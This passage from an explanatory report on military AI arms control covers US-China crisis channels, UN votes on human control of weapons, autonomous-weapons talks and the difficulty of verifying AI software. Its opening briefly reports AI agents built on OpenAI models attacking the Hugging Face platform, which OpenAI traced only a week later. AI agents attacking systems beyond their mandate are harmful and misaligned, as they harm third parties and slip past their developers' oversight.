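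Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. This dependence on companies is a bigger difference from 1963 than the technology is. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going because he commanded them. When AI agents built with OpenAI's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI did not conclude that they were probably its own until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. If the target had been a Chinese military network, Washington would not have known that week that it had anything to warn Beijing about.

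A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American and Soviet governments, by contrast, wanted the 1963 hotline to work because the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened them.

Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying on 20 November that they had agreed on "no major military operation" without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It reports Xi saying that AI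 should always remain under human control.

Even if Bessent's wording is exact, "major" excludes most of the incidents that start crises. Firing a single torpedo or shooting down one surveillance plane is not a major operation. The word "involved" is also loose, since a commander who only switches on a swarm has been involved in whatever it does next.

### Votes and treaty talks at the United Nations

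In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The states voting against included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

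The first three had already made their own promises of human control. They may have voted as they did because the text covers whole command systems, not just the decision to launch. The vote appears to be the latest on this question. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and this one mainly shows that nuclear-armed governments prefer to write such promises themselves.

American policy on military AI more broadly has moved closer to Russia's. In November 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed a committee resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi also voted against its successor.

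In December 2026, the 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control (95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)). All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

Autonomous weapons have their own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before their review conference in November 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and 163 states called at the UN for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year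 mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker agreement, which gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections had cancelled some formal sessions, and that any decision needs the consent of all 128 parties. Some observers therefore want to move the negotiations elsewhere. This would avoid the vetoes, but the resulting treaty might not include the countries most likely to build the weapons.

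A binding protocol would still leave much of the escalation problem unsolved, because the CCW talks are mainly about protecting civilians and assigning responsibility under the laws of war. An uncrewed boat could correctly identify a foreign destroyer as a warship rather than a ferry, sink it during a standoff, and start a war.

### Why inspectors can't count autonomy

Arms control treaties between the superpowers relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads, and either side's experts could check the reading. There is no comparable instrument for AI. Methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet give results that experts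 generally accept.

Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. Inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If they find none, the result stays useful for a while, because fitting warheads to many missiles takes time and satellites may notice the work. Now suppose the country has 400 drones and has promised that none will fire without a person's approval. Inspectors could examine every drone and find the approved software on all of them, but the owner could replace the software on all 400 that night.

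To make it harder to change a drone's software secretly, engineers could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and check it again later. But a match proves only that the file is the same, and the drone might be running a different one. To rule that out, inspectors would need tamper-proof hardware inside the drone, and both sides would have to trust it. The drone's owner, however, wants to keep its workings secret from those inspectors, because a rival who could read the targeting software would learn how to fool it.

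Control over supplies is no substitute, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

### Rules for what outsiders can see

Horowitz and Scharre's proposed incidents agreement answers this objection well because it would regulate how a system behaves, so nobody would have to inspect its code. The US and Soviet navies never checked a Soviet captain's orders, only whether he had aimed his guns. A rule that keeps uncrewed vessels a certain distance from missile submarines' home ports would work the same way, whatever software the vessels run, because radar and satellites can often show who broke it.

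Rules of conduct are easiest to enforce when rivals meet often and can retaliate in small ways. They are weaker against a surprise attack, since a country can obey them for years and then break them once. Unlike a treaty that limits missile numbers, they don't restrict what a country is able to do on the day it decides to cheat. But most of the incidents of October 1962 were patrols, signals and routine flights that somebody could have misread, and rules of conduct are well suited to incidents of that kind.

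Communication doesn't require inspectors either. A government warned that a drone is malfunctioning may suspect a lie, but it can compare the warning with what the drone does next.

Nuclear command is the hardest of the three to verify, because outsiders can't see whether a person or a program makes the final decision. The Arms Control Association proposes "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These are also software, so they raise the same verification problem. Kimball also suggests that nuclear states stop planning to retaliate promptly, which would make the software less important. If warheads were kept in storage, no program could launch them within minutes, and satellites might be able to detect the crews and vehicles bringing them out.

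The largest nuclear powers would have to accept a slower response, and they are not close to doing so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and inspections had stopped in 2020.
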